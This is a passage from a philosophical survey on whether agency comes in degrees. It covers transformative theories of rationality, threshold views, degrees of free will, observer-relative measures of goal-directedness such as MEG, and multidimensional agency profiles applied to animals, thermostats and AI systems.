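A transformative theorist can still say that these accounts don't measure what makes a person an agent. That may be true of agency in the narrow sense of intentional action, but it gives no reason to doubt that agency in the broad sense comes in degrees across bacteria, rats and people.

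### What becomes of animal perception

According to McLear, Boyle defends a view on which there is no single sense in which a person and an ape both perceive the fruit hanging from a tree. *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, the abstract of a talk at Washington University in St. Louis, objects that if animals don't perceive in precisely the sense in which people do, they don't perceive at all. Since some animals do perceive, it concludes that the transformative theory is false.

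The talk's argument depends on distinguishing an epistemic and a reflective side of how rational creatures use perception. Knowing where fruit is would presumably belong to the epistemic side, and thinking about whether to trust one's eyes to the reflective side. An ape that climbs straight to the right branch seems to know where the fruit is, whether or not it can think about its eyesight. If so, a theory that makes perception itself depend on reflection conflates the two sides.

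Transformative theorists can deny that there are only two possibilities. An equilateral triangle and a right-angled triangle differ in kind, but both are fully triangles. Ward similarly accepts that when he and Nelly the dog each leap to catch a frisbee, they are in a sense doing the same thing. They share a general type of ability, and reason gives his a different structure. This answers the objection well, but it also helps graded accounts, because if people and dogs share a general ability to perceive and act, we can ask which has more of it.

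It is hard to see what evidence could decide between Hubert Dreyfus's theory of skill and John McDowell's. Ward describes how a baseball fielder can catch a high ball without calculating where it will land. She only has to run so that the ball appears to move through her visual field at a constant rate. Dreyfus regarded skills like this as a basic layer that we share with animals and infants, with rational thought added on top. McDowell held that adult human perception and action always involve concepts. Suppose the fielder lets a foul ball drop because catching it would allow a runner to score. McDowell can say that her understanding of the game shapes how she sees the ball, while Dreyfus can say that rational thought kept the basic skill from operating as it normally does.

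Physiology may not help either. McLear reports that James Conant, another transformative theorist, allows that an animal's sensory equipment might be physiologically indistinguishable from ours even though its capacity to perceive is completely different in kind.

### Between frosting and batter

McLear thinks the choice between the two theories is too stark. He divides the transformative view into three commitments. "No addition" means rational capacities are not simply added to an independent stock of other capacities. "Individuation" means a rational animal's senses, desires and feelings are either rational themselves or depend on reason to be the capacities they are. "Actualization" means having reason affects when these capacities operate and what content they have.

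Boyle, Herder and Hegel accept all three. McLear argues that one can reject individuation and keep the other two, and he attributes this moderate view to Kant. On his reading, reason changes perception through rational control of attention. Suppose a botanist and her dog look at the same bush. She decides to check whether the leaves have toothed edges, so she looks closely and sees something she would otherwise have missed. Reason has changed what her eyesight does and what she learns from it, but her eyesight can still be the same capacity as the dog's.

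The moderate view is compatible with a graded account, because nested control requires a higher layer to influence a lower one in this way. It also gives the additive theorist part of an answer to the Interaction Problem, since it describes one way reason and perception work together. But it doesn't explain how what the botanist sees gives her a reason to believe something, so the additive theorist would still need the reply that perception represents the world before reason does anything with it.

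Another difficulty is how far reason's influence extends. Hegarty (2025), in *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of 'Creeping Rationalism'*, starts from some transformative theorists' claim that a capacity is rational if we can sensibly ask "Why?" about some of its exercises. We can ask a man why he is holding his breath, and he may answer that he is trying to cure his hiccups. By this test, breathing is a rational capacity, as is walking. But transformative theorists also hold that natural science can't completely explain rational capacities, because reasons justify beliefs and actions, and justification is not a scientific notion. Together these claims imply that physiologists could never completely explain breathing, which would be surprising.

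The natural response is to restrict the capacities that reason transforms. Hegarty argues that the initially promising restrictions are either circular or incompatible with the theory's core commitments. For instance, it would be circular to say that the question "Why?" reveals a rational capacity only when the capacity is already of the rational kind. A theorist could avoid this problem by giving up the claim that science can't explain rational capacities, but Hegarty considers this claim part of what makes a theory transformative.

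Boyle's more recent work seems to leave room for some addition. It treats a basic self-awareness as essential to the human mind but the capacity for reflection as a further accomplishment. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, calls this a "striking 'additive' element" and questions whether it fits with the rest of Boyle's view. If reflection is an accomplishment, people may achieve it to different extents, though that would be a difference among rational agents rather than between people and rats.

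### Thresholds with degrees above them

A threshold view needs only a condition for agency that a system either meets or fails, so it can omit any account of how reason affects perception. O'Connor (2009) combines a threshold with degrees in *Degrees of Freedom*, holding that freedom of choice requires an all-or-nothing capacity but varies along several dimensions from one conscious choice to another.

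In a simplified form with one dimension, we could write

freedom of a choice = c × d,

where c is 1 if the chooser has the capacity and 0 if not, and d is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose d measures how well the chooser understands her own motives. A student who picks a career after months of honest thought might score 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, and the same student might score 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 when she snaps at a friend without knowing why. A creature without the capacity scores 0 however sophisticated it is in other ways. The difference between 0.2 and 0.9 is one of degree, while the difference between having and lacking the capacity is one of kind. Barzegar and colleagues' agency threshold, with levels of modelling above it, has the same structure.

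Kant's theory lacks the second factor, which makes degrees of responsibility difficult to explain. *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* describes his view that every human action is either entirely free or entirely determined by nature. The paper examines and rejects three attempts to reconcile this view with degrees of responsibility.

Other threshold theorists can accept that every ingredient of agency varies and still deny that agency does. They need agency to be what John Rawls called a range property in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). If a circle has a radius of 1, points 0.1 and 0.9 from the centre are equally inside it, while a point 1.1 from the centre is outside. Rawls used this idea to explain how people who differ in their moral capacities can be owed equal justice, provided that they have those capacities to some minimum degree.

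"Agent" could be a range property too. If a bacterium and a human both count as agents simply because they meet the conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues, then meeting them in a more elaborate way would not necessarily make the human more of an agent.

However, anyone can turn a quantity into a range property by choosing a cut-off. People between 150 and 200 cm tall are all equally within that range, but some are taller than others. So a threshold theorist needs a reason to care about the range rather than the position within it. Rawls had one, because he wanted to know who is owed justice, not who is best at giving it. A biologist who wants to know which things have interests of their own might also need only a yes or no. Someone who wants to predict how much a creature can change its surroundings would need to know its position within the range.

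*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* sets a demanding threshold for agency. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the action it expects to be best. All three conditions are necessary, so a system that perfectly meets only two is not partly an agent. A thermostat fails the first condition, but a rat that pictures both arms of a maze before choosing might meet all three.

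The paper argues that a purely quantum system can't meet this standard, largely because no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The system has to copy information from its surroundings to build a model, and it has to try out actions on several copies of that model to compare them. It also can't reliably select the best action, because quantum dynamics are linear.

Yet the standard depends on quantities that vary by degree. The best general method for turning one qubit, the smallest unit of quantum information, into two produces imperfect copies, each matching the original with a fidelity of 5/6. If a system copied ten unrelated qubits this way, one at a time, each copy of the whole set would have a fidelity of (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. The paper concludes that approximate copies aren't accurate or general enough for agency. But "enough" and "reliably" each mark a point on a scale.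 Someone who thinks agency comes in degrees could accept every calculation in the paper and still ask why a system just below that point has no agency at all.

### Freedom in degrees

Philosophers of action have a more direct case for degrees, because people often seem partly free. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, accepts that some actions are free and others are not, but holds that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive to reasons for or against it. Suppose five good reasons not to light a cigarette might come up, such as a child in the room or a doctor's warning. A smoker who would respond to four of them smokes more freely than one who would respond only to the child. This count is crude, because reasons differ in importance and a person may recognize a reason but still fail to act on it.

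Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, reaches a similar view from an account of how we explain actions. He holds that when we say Josephine went upstairs to get her shoes, we are stating the aim of her behaviour, not what caused her legs to move. To find the aim, we look for the theory that makes the most rational sense of her. Her behaviour should be a suitable way to reach the goal the theory gives her, and that goal should have some value given her situation. The theory should also fit what she would have done in other circumstances, such as going to the kitchen if she had thought her shoes were there.

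Behaviour can make more or less sense by this test, so Sehon concludes that an action is free to the extent that we can make rational sense of the agent at the time. A man on a diet who accepts an exquisite fruit tart at a special dinner is still substantially free, because the choice was a close call. Sehon contrasts him with a woman whose body doesn't respond to the hormone leptin, so she feels ravenous nearly all the time. She eats a bag of cookies although she knows she will regret it, and would have eaten them almost no matter what. Satisfying hunger is an intelligible goal, but her behaviour hardly responds to what matters most to her, so she is considerably less free. A severe drug addict is only minimally free. Someone who collapses when lightning strikes her is not free at all, since she would have fallen whatever she wanted.

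This gives a finer ranking of addicts than Frankfurt's. Sehon agrees that a willing addict is freer than a comparable unwilling one, since her behaviour fits her values better. But he ranks a willing heroin addict whose life is collapsing far below a willing coffee drinker, who would probably cut down if she learned coffee was seriously harming her. Both endorse their habits, so Frankfurt's test doesn't distinguish them.

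Sehon also polled 18 students in a philosophy of mind class, who rated how free two actions were:

| Action | Completely free | B | C | D | Completely unfree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking against one's best judgment, feeling unable to help it | 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Eating 20 cookies because of a leptin receptor mutation | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

In each case, 13 of the 18 chose a middle answer. This is weak evidence because the class was small and because a student who thinks that freedom is all or nothing but can't decide about the smoker would also pick C. A five-point scale encourages such answers.

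Sehon recognizes that intuitions alone can't easily distinguish degrees from vagueness, so he relies on our practice of reducing blame rather than forcing a yes-or-no judgment of responsibility. We usually hold a recovering alcoholic responsible for going on a binge, but less so if, through no fault of her own, she was surrounded by people pressing her to drink.

### Whether these are degrees of agency

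Both sides can accept that the smoker is less free when she lights a cigarette than when she fetches a glass of water. They disagree about what that means for agency. Some of the evidence supports less than it seems to.

Blame depends on more than a person's capacity to act. An alcoholic has the same abilities at a party as at home, and only the pressure on her differs. She may deserve less blame for what she does at the party, but it would be strange to say that being there makes her less of an agent.

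The legal philosopher Michael Moore's theory shows that degrees of responsibility don't settle where thresholds belong, either. Kaiserman (2023), in *Moore on Degrees of Responsibility*, reports that Moore found a potentially "disquieting implication" in his own account, which provided a scale of responsibility but no binary distinction between responsible and non-responsible conduct. A court that has to convict or acquit could still choose a cut-off on that scale, but the scale wouldn't determine where the cut-off should be.

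Addiction is better evidence, since it affects how well someone can respond to reasons. But Sehon's measure applies to what a person does at a particular time. The woman who eats the cookies may chair a difficult meeting well an hour later. If her agency were just the freedom of her current behaviour, it would rise and fall several times a day and disappear when she fell asleep. A threshold theorist can say that she is equally an agent throughout but exercises her agency better at some times than at others.

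Sehon answers that the degree to which behaviour is goal-directed varies with its freedom. The woman's eating the cookies is therefore less of an action than fetching her shoes would be, rather than a full action done badly. If agency is the capacity to act, and acting comes in degrees, then agency plausibly does too. But Sehon still denies that a rock is an agent at all, because being an agent requires a complex set of goals, or what he calls a life. Like O'Connor's, his account therefore has a minimum with variation above it, although his minimum need not be sharp.

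The best evidence against a threshold comes from cases where the capacity grows. Sehon holds his ten-year-old daughter largely responsible for what she does, but he didn't hold her responsible as a newborn, when even the movements of her limbs seemed beyond her control. He finds it almost silly to suppose that there was a magic moment in between when this changed. A threshold theorist can reply that a capacity may be missing while its parts accumulate, just as a bridge that is 90% complete carries nobody across the river. But not everything built gradually works this way, since clearing half of a path through a wood gets people halfway.

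Child development mostly looks gradual. Tomasello's eight-month-old, who finds a toy under one cloth but often fails with two, can already do some of what complete control will let her do. The ability to give reasons also seems to develop gradually, since a small child can say why she hit her brother long before she can say why she is in a bad mood. If the ability to answer "Why?" spreads from some actions to others, a child can use part of it before she has the rest.

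### Gradual origins

Evolution seems to provide an even stronger argument that agency comes in degrees. Every animal differs only slightly from its parents, so no rational animal had parents that completely lacked reason. One might infer that people and their distant ancestors can differ only in degree.

The inference is invalid, because small steps can add up to a difference in kind. Suppose we scatter 10,000 buttons on a floor and tie randomly chosen pairs together with thread. With 2,500 threads, the largest connected cluster will contain only a few dozen buttons. A giant cluster forms once there are more than about 5,000 threads. It contains about 5,800 buttons with 7,500 threads, and about 8,000 with 10,000 threads. No single thread makes the difference, but the buttons clearly go from forming only small clusters to being mostly connected. The giant cluster keeps growing after it forms,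 so this case has both a threshold and degrees above it.

A capacity for reasons might have arisen in this way if it depends on many abilities becoming connected, though nobody has shown that it did. A gradual history is compatible with both views, so defenders of degrees need evidence about what the intermediate creatures could do.

That evidence counts mainly against a sharp line around human beings. In a footnote to another work, McLear says that research on animal cognition, including work on apes, whales, dolphins, dogs and crows, makes a bright line between rational humans and non-rational animals implausible. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, argues that if some animals work out how to achieve their ends in ways that involve individual innovation, they are probably self-conscious. An ape that invented a new way to reach food would then probably be self-conscious, a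 trait that philosophers in Kant's tradition connect with rationality. This would move or blur the boundary, but it wouldn't show that there isn't one.

Intermediate creatures are hardest to account for if one accepts McLear's individuation commitment, the claim that an animal's senses either depend on reason for what they are or do not. Someone who accepts it has to decide which is true of a three-year-old who can give reasons for some of her beliefs. They could allow borderline cases, but a long series of children, each a little better at reasoning than the one before, looks more like a series of degrees than like two kinds with a few unclear cases between them.

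Ward's version does better, because he explains how the transformation happens. As children grow up in a culture, they learn to communicate and negotiate about what things mean, and this changes how they perceive those things and deal with them. A toddler who learns that a cup belongs to her sister no longer sees it as just something to grab. She can learn this about one object at a time, and gradually get better at arguing about it. Reason could then permeate her whole way of acting and still do so more at six than at three.

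## The view that the degree depends on the observer's choices

To ask how much agency a thermostat has, we must first decide what counts as the thermostat. Abel and colleagues argue that every verdict about agency depends on such choices, which together form a reference frame. They start from the conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues but split the last in two, so an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to its circumstances. A frame specifies what counts as meeting each condition. If Abel and colleagues are right, the claim that a rat has more agency than a thermostat is incomplete without a reference frame.

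### Four choices about a thermostat

If we draw the boundary around the box on the wall, the system senses the temperature and switches a heater, so it is at least a candidate for agency. If we draw it around the metal strip inside the box, the system is only a piece of metal that bends as it warms. If we draw it around the whole house, the system keeps its own interior warm in winter, a little like a mammal. Abel and colleagues concede that the choice of boundary may seem different from the others, since it determines which system we are asking about. They reply that their argument doesn't depend on boundaries alone.

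Whether the thermostat is the source of its action depends on which causes we include. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions affected the world differently. If somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat fails the test. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe fails because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

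A working thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping the room at 20°. But Abel and colleagues point out that we could attribute the same goal to a broken thermostat whose output never changes. We could even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need a further principle to dismiss some of these goals as meaningless.

A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. It adapts each time it switches if the observer counts any change of output as adaptation, but never if the observer counts only a change in its rule.

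If each of the four conditions has two reasonable readings, there are 2⁴ = 16 frames. If the thermostat meets each condition on only one reading, it is an agent in only one of the 16. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame, and a proof that agency depends on one, to later work. The thermostat is a convenient example because people already disagree about whether it is an agent. It is less clear that a reasonable change of frame could make an adult human fail any of the four conditions.

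### Why behaviour doesn't reveal a goal

The problem with goals has a precise version in reinforcement learning. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns a greater total. Suppose the reward is always zero. Then

total reward = 0 + 0 + … + 0 = 0

for every policy. No policy does better than any other, so all of them are optimal, and anything that behaves at all is perfectly pursuing this empty goal. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, observe that such an attribution makes no false predictions, but only because it makes no substantive predictions.

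Excluding the zero function isn't enough, because we could also give a system a reward of 1 whenever it does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, and its behaviour would still be optimal. More ordinary goals can also be hard to tell apart. A thermostat might be keeping the room warm or keeping its own sensor warm, and in a normal house the two go together. If an experimenter held a hot-water bottle against the sensor, the heater would stay off while the room got colder, which counts against the goal of keeping the room warm. Experiments like this can rule out some goals, but there may always be others that no one has yet distinguished.

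*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) accepts this dependence on the observer. It treats a system's dynamics as physical and testable, but its goal as something an observer imposes. The observer might be an engineer with a specification or a biologist with a hypothesis about evolution. Another observer might attribute a different goal to the same system.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

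We can choose among goals by asking which ones help us predict what a system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea, taken from Dennett, into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

In their simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. We want to know how much it helps to assume that the mouse wants cheese, with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. A perfect cheese-seeker would never go the wrong way, so the assumption has to allow for mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success and, for each one, the most random policy that achieves it. Here these policies have the form

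probability of going toward the cheese = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β),

where β represents how reliably the mouse pursues its goal. If β = 0, the mouse chooses at random. If β = ln 2, the probability is 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which fits this mouse best. MEG is the average logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting policy gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same average for a coin toss:

MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

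| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the avoiding mouse's score a negative sign if one wants to distinguish the two.

This measure solves the problem of the zero reward function. If the mouse didn't care about the outcome, every policy would be equally successful, and the most random one would be a coin toss. The zero reward function therefore predicts the mouse's behavior no better than chance and scores zero. When the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score of any goal in a chosen class.

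MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a simulated 4 × 10 grid, where an agent had to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it toward the edge. The score fell as the agent acted at random more often. When the share of random moves rose from 10% to 50%, the score for the official goal fell from 2.4 to 0.2, and the score for the best goal a neural network could find fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

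They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal area, and measured an optimal policy each time:

| Length of the goal area in squares | MEG for the official goal | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the official goal fell by about half because many policies can reach a large area, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying to. The score for the best goal found hardly changed, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the area, which was consistent with a goal of reaching only that part. (In the first row, the best goal found scores less than the official one because the search can miss better goals.) In the last row, the same agent scores 18.9 or 35.4 depending on which goals the observer considers.

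MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its own actions can count as its goal. The researchers interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a system is goal-directed, so it isn't obviously a degree of agency. Each choice between two actions can add at most 0.69 to the score, so a thermostat that switches correctly 1,000 times could score 693. We would be very sure that it was regulating the temperature, but it would not have a thousand times as much agency as a mouse that made one choice. A heater that is stuck on could also get the maximum score, since it does what we would expect of something that wanted the room as hot as possible.

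### Looking inside the system

A low score might mean that a system lacks a goal or that it isn't very good at reaching it. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing language models' performance with the best they could achieve given their measured abilities. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, instead looked for beliefs inside a language model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to navigate grids with walls, and trained classifiers to reconstruct from its internal activity where it represented itself, the goal and the walls.

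On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many apparent failures may therefore have been sensible attempts to reach the goal by a system with a poor map. This is suggestive, but many wrong moves would also be right on a map with the goal in a random place, since two of the four directions often lead closer to a goal. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than they fitted the map. Arghal and colleagues found that changing the internal activity in one layer of the network did not change what the model did, so they haven't shown that it used the map. An observer must still decide whether to judge its moves by the real grid or by the map.

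Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor internal activity can give an objective measure. Their main objection to behavioural measures is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Experiments can rule out some of these goals, but we can then describe the remaining ones more finely. Measures like MEG also assume a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

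Rajcic and Søgaard have two main objections to identifying a system's goals by looking inside it. The first is that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The second objection is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may have learned to search for cheese while representing only something yellow.

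This experiment shows only that two kinds of classifier couldn't tell from a network's raw weights what it had learned. It doesn't show that there was no fact about this, since we could find out by checking which examples from both tasks the network classified correctly. The argument about specificity is more persuasive, but it mainly shows that a goal may have no uniquely correct description. Whether we say a mouse wants cheese or cheddar, it still differs from one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject measurement altogether. They think a score describes how well a model fits a system, and that researchers should state the model's assumptions.

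### Agency as ignored causes

Physicists often describe what a system does when somebody acts on it, such as how a gas heats up when we compress it. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, points out that a gas heats up in the same way whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives air down a mountainside. Both count as agents with respect to the gas, because we start the description with the push and ignore whatever caused it. He concludes that agency always consists in ignoring some physical links.

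For Rovelli, a meteorite that hits the Moon is an external agent if we are interested only in the Moon. A computer that controls a door is an internal agent, because we could reconstruct how it works. A man deciding whether to open the door is an independent agent, because his internal dynamics are too complex for us to reconstruct. This last category depends on what we know. If neuroscientists learned to predict the man's decision, he would stop being an independent agent, although nothing about him would have changed. A degree of agency based on this idea would therefore partly measure how little we know about the agent.

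But Rovelli doesn't think our sense of an open future is an illusion. If we describe the world by its large-scale features, such as temperatures and the positions of doors, many microscopic arrangements fit the same description, and they can lead to different large-scale futures. A choice among N alternatives then produces log₂ N bits of information and requires at least as large an increase in entropy. In Rovelli's model, a hot body occasionally touches one of N cooler ones and warms it, which selects that one from the N. If all the bodies had the same temperature, no selection could occur.

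Once we have decided which large-scale features to describe, physics sets this limit regardless of our interests. However, the hot body isn't steering toward anything. The limit shows how much selection is possible, but not how much of it serves an end.

### Patterns that are visible only from a stance

Dennett's position lies between the view that things have agency regardless of who observes them and the view that we project it onto them. He says we can predict a system from the physical stance, by considering what it is made of, from the design stance, by considering what it is built to do, or from the intentional stance, by considering what it believes and wants. Rajcic and Søgaard think that anyone who relies on the intentional stance must give up objective measurement, since several interpretations may predict equally well. Dennett holds that a pattern can be real even if we can see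 it only by taking a particular stance.

A record of a thermostat shows how this is possible. Suppose we have 1,000 temperature readings and want to record whether the heater was on at each one. A full list takes 1,000 bits. But if the heater was on when the room was below 20° and off otherwise, with ten exceptions, we can state that rule and use about 78 bits to identify the exceptions. Anyone can check that the second record is shorter and loses nothing. If coin tosses had controlled the heater, no rule would have saved much. The pattern is in the record, even if only someone interested in temperature would look for it.

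This doesn't yet show that the thermostat wants anything, because the design stance gives the same rule. But knowing that the adult wants to move abroad lets us predict that she will refuse a two-year lease and look for another route if her first visa application fails. We could hardly predict this from her muscles and nerves. One could therefore grade agency by how much worse our predictions become when we stop mentioning goals. However, the result would depend on who is predicting, as it does with Yudkowsky's rule for attributing preferences to a system.

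### Relative doesn't mean arbitrary

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective and not an objective feature of a system. But velocity depends on a frame, and it is perfectly objective. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. Both figures are correct, and we can convert one into the other:

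velocity relative to platform = velocity relative to train + 30.

Near the speed of light, physicists use a different rule, but they know that one too.

The comparison also helps with the regress of observers that worried Barandiaran and colleagues, which *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises again. A frame is not an observer, so the passenger moves at 31 metres per second relative to the platform even if nobody is standing on it. Similarly, a thermostat could meet a condition relative to a boundary even if nobody had drawn it.

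Unlike velocity, agency has no general rule for converting a result from one frame to another. If we know only that an agent scores 18.9 for the official goal, we can't calculate its score of 35.4 for a better one. But there are some partial rules. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system that can affect one thing only through another scores at least as high for the nearer thing as for the more distant one. For example, if a thermostat affects people's comfort only through the room's temperature, it must be at least as goal-directed toward the temperature as toward their comfort.

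Jørgensen and colleagues give another partial rule for moving between a detailed description and a simpler one. The simpler description is valid if changing something in the detailed model has the same result as making the corresponding change in the simpler one. They simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on pollution, and treated each country as a single agent with its own preferences. When some citizens' preferences changed, treating countries as agents reduced the error in predicting pollution by 95% under one voting system and by 89% when the median vote decided, compared with assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, it increased the error by 9%. An observer can choose to describe any country as an agent, but in these simulations how well that description predicted pollution depended on the voting system rather than on the observer's choice.

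Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that we can't always create an agent by describing a system more simply. Suppose none of the system's parts would change its own policy, whatever changed in the other parts or the surroundings. If the simpler description keeps every difference in the information the system responds to, the whole can't be an agent in that description, except in the trivial sense that a constant goal allows.

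### Comparisons that survive a change of frame

Tsiokos accepts that his measures depend on the chosen variables and time horizon, but denies that this makes them arbitrary, because he compares systems only under matching choices. This prevents us from favouring one system by giving it a longer horizon. But different sets of matching choices can still rank the same systems in opposite orders, as they did for the agents in the small room and the corridor.

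A comparison is more secure if the same system ranks higher in every reasonable frame. For example, the planner on the open grid is more likely than the agent that moves at random to get to any reachable destination we choose as the goal. We can therefore rank the two without knowing which destination matters or how to weigh one against another.

The adult and the thermostat are nearly as clear a case. She could watch a thermometer and work the heater by hand, but the thermostat can't do anything else that she does. Any frame that counts the thermostat's ability to regulate the temperature must also count hers. This argument works only for frames that consider what a system can do. MEG could score the thermostat higher, because it would do the job more reliably than an adult, who can get bored or fall asleep.

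The rat and the bacterium are harder to compare, because each can do things that the other can't. A rat can learn its way through a maze, but it can't live inside another animal's gut and swim toward a trace of sugar there. To rank the rat higher, an observer has to decide which abilities matter. The bacterium and the thermostat are even harder to compare, because the bacterium had less empowerment in the simplified one-step example, but only the bacterium makes its own sensors.

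## Whether one scale can rank all agents

The rat and the bacterium may be hard to compare because agency has several dimensions, and no rule determines how much of one makes up for a lack of another. If so, an agent can be rated on each dimension but has no overall amount of agency, and for some pairs of agents, the question of which has more agency has no answer.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung developed his version of this view mainly to describe AI systems, but it also covers animals and people. He treats an agent as a point in a space with five dimensions:

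| Dimension | A little of it | A lot of it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking or maintaining certain states in many situations, as bacteria do | Choosing actions by working out the value of their likely outcomes |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, as all animals do | Relying more on what one has learned than on what is innate |
| Efficacy | Affecting a virtual world, or the real one under supervision | Changing the physical world without anyone's help |
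| Planning | Having learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | Making coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs that can combine with different desires | Reflecting on one's reasons and endorsing or rejecting them |

He takes efficacy and planning from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), which lists characteristics of increasing agency without defining agency itself.

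Dung thinks the other four dimensions add to agency only in a system that has goals. A robot that moved at random might start by itself and knock over furniture, but its independence would serve no goal. So his account requires some goal-directedness, and agents that meet this minimum can vary along all five dimensions.

Dung's main argument for profiles is that people use the notion of agency for different purposes. Someone who worries that an AI system might accumulate power needs to know whether it can plan far ahead and act without human help. Someone who wonders whether its interests matter morally may care more about whether it can reflect on those interests and endorse them. Two systems could have the same total score but differ in the ability that matters for the question being asked.

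He keeps the phrase "more agency". Taken literally, "A has higher agency than B" is true if A is at least equal to B on every dimension and higher on at least one. When neither system meets this condition, we can still compare them on a particular dimension.

Dung also assumes that each dimension is unified, which is doubtful for autonomy. A young spider starts spinning a web unprompted and needs no practice, so it has learned very little. A chatbot has learned nearly everything it can do, but it acts only when prompted. Dung would rank the spider higher, because he counts learning only in a system that already acts unprompted. Someone who saw no reason for that rule would treat acting unprompted and learning as two separate dimensions, and would have no way to rank the spider against the chatbot.

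### Scoring four systems

Suppose we score a thermostat, a bacterium, a chess program and an adult human from 0 to 10 on four dimensions, including lookahead, which is how far ahead a system can compare outcomes. The scores are illustrative, and other people would choose different ones.

| System | Self-maintenance | Lookahead | Self-modelling | Breadth of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
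| Bacterium | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chess program | 0 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Adult human | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The adult scores higher than the thermostat on every dimension, so we can rank her above it without deciding which dimensions matter most. We can't rank the bacterium against the chess program this way, because the bacterium maintains itself but the program looks much further ahead. The result is a partial order, like the one López-Díaz and Gershenson get by deleting relations from a diagram.

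We could force a ranking by giving each dimension a weight w and adding up the results:

total = w₁ × self-maintenance + w₂ × lookahead + w₃ × self-modelling + w₄ × breadth.

| Weights | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 35 |
| Lookahead counts double | 1 | 13 | 19 | 44 |
| Self-maintenance counts double | 1 | 20 | 11 | 43 |

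The bacterium and the program have the same scores for self-modelling and breadth, so only the other two weights affect which ranks higher. The bacterium does if 8w₁ + w₂ > 8w₂, or when w₁ is more than seven eighths of w₂. Facts about the two systems don't determine whether it is, so an observer has to choose the weights as well as the boundary and the goal. However, no set of positive weights would rank the thermostat above the adult.

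Equal weights aren't neutral. If the scores only rank the systems, as the Mohs scale ranks minerals, we could just as well have given the program 9.5 for lookahead and the adult 10. The order on that dimension would be unchanged, but with equal weights the program would now outscore the bacterium 12.5 to 12. Adding the scores may also count one ability twice. Sripada's smoker gained options by representing her own craving, so some of what raises her score for self-modelling also raises her score for breadth.

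If we multiply the scores instead, the bacterium gets 8 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 16 and the adult gets 5,832, but the thermostat and the chess program both get zero, because a zero on any dimension makes the product zero. Multiplying would suit someone who thinks, like Barandiaran and colleagues, that nothing can be an agent unless it maintains itself. Someone who thinks foresight can partly make up for a lack of self-maintenance would prefer to add, so we need a theory of agency to choose the formula.

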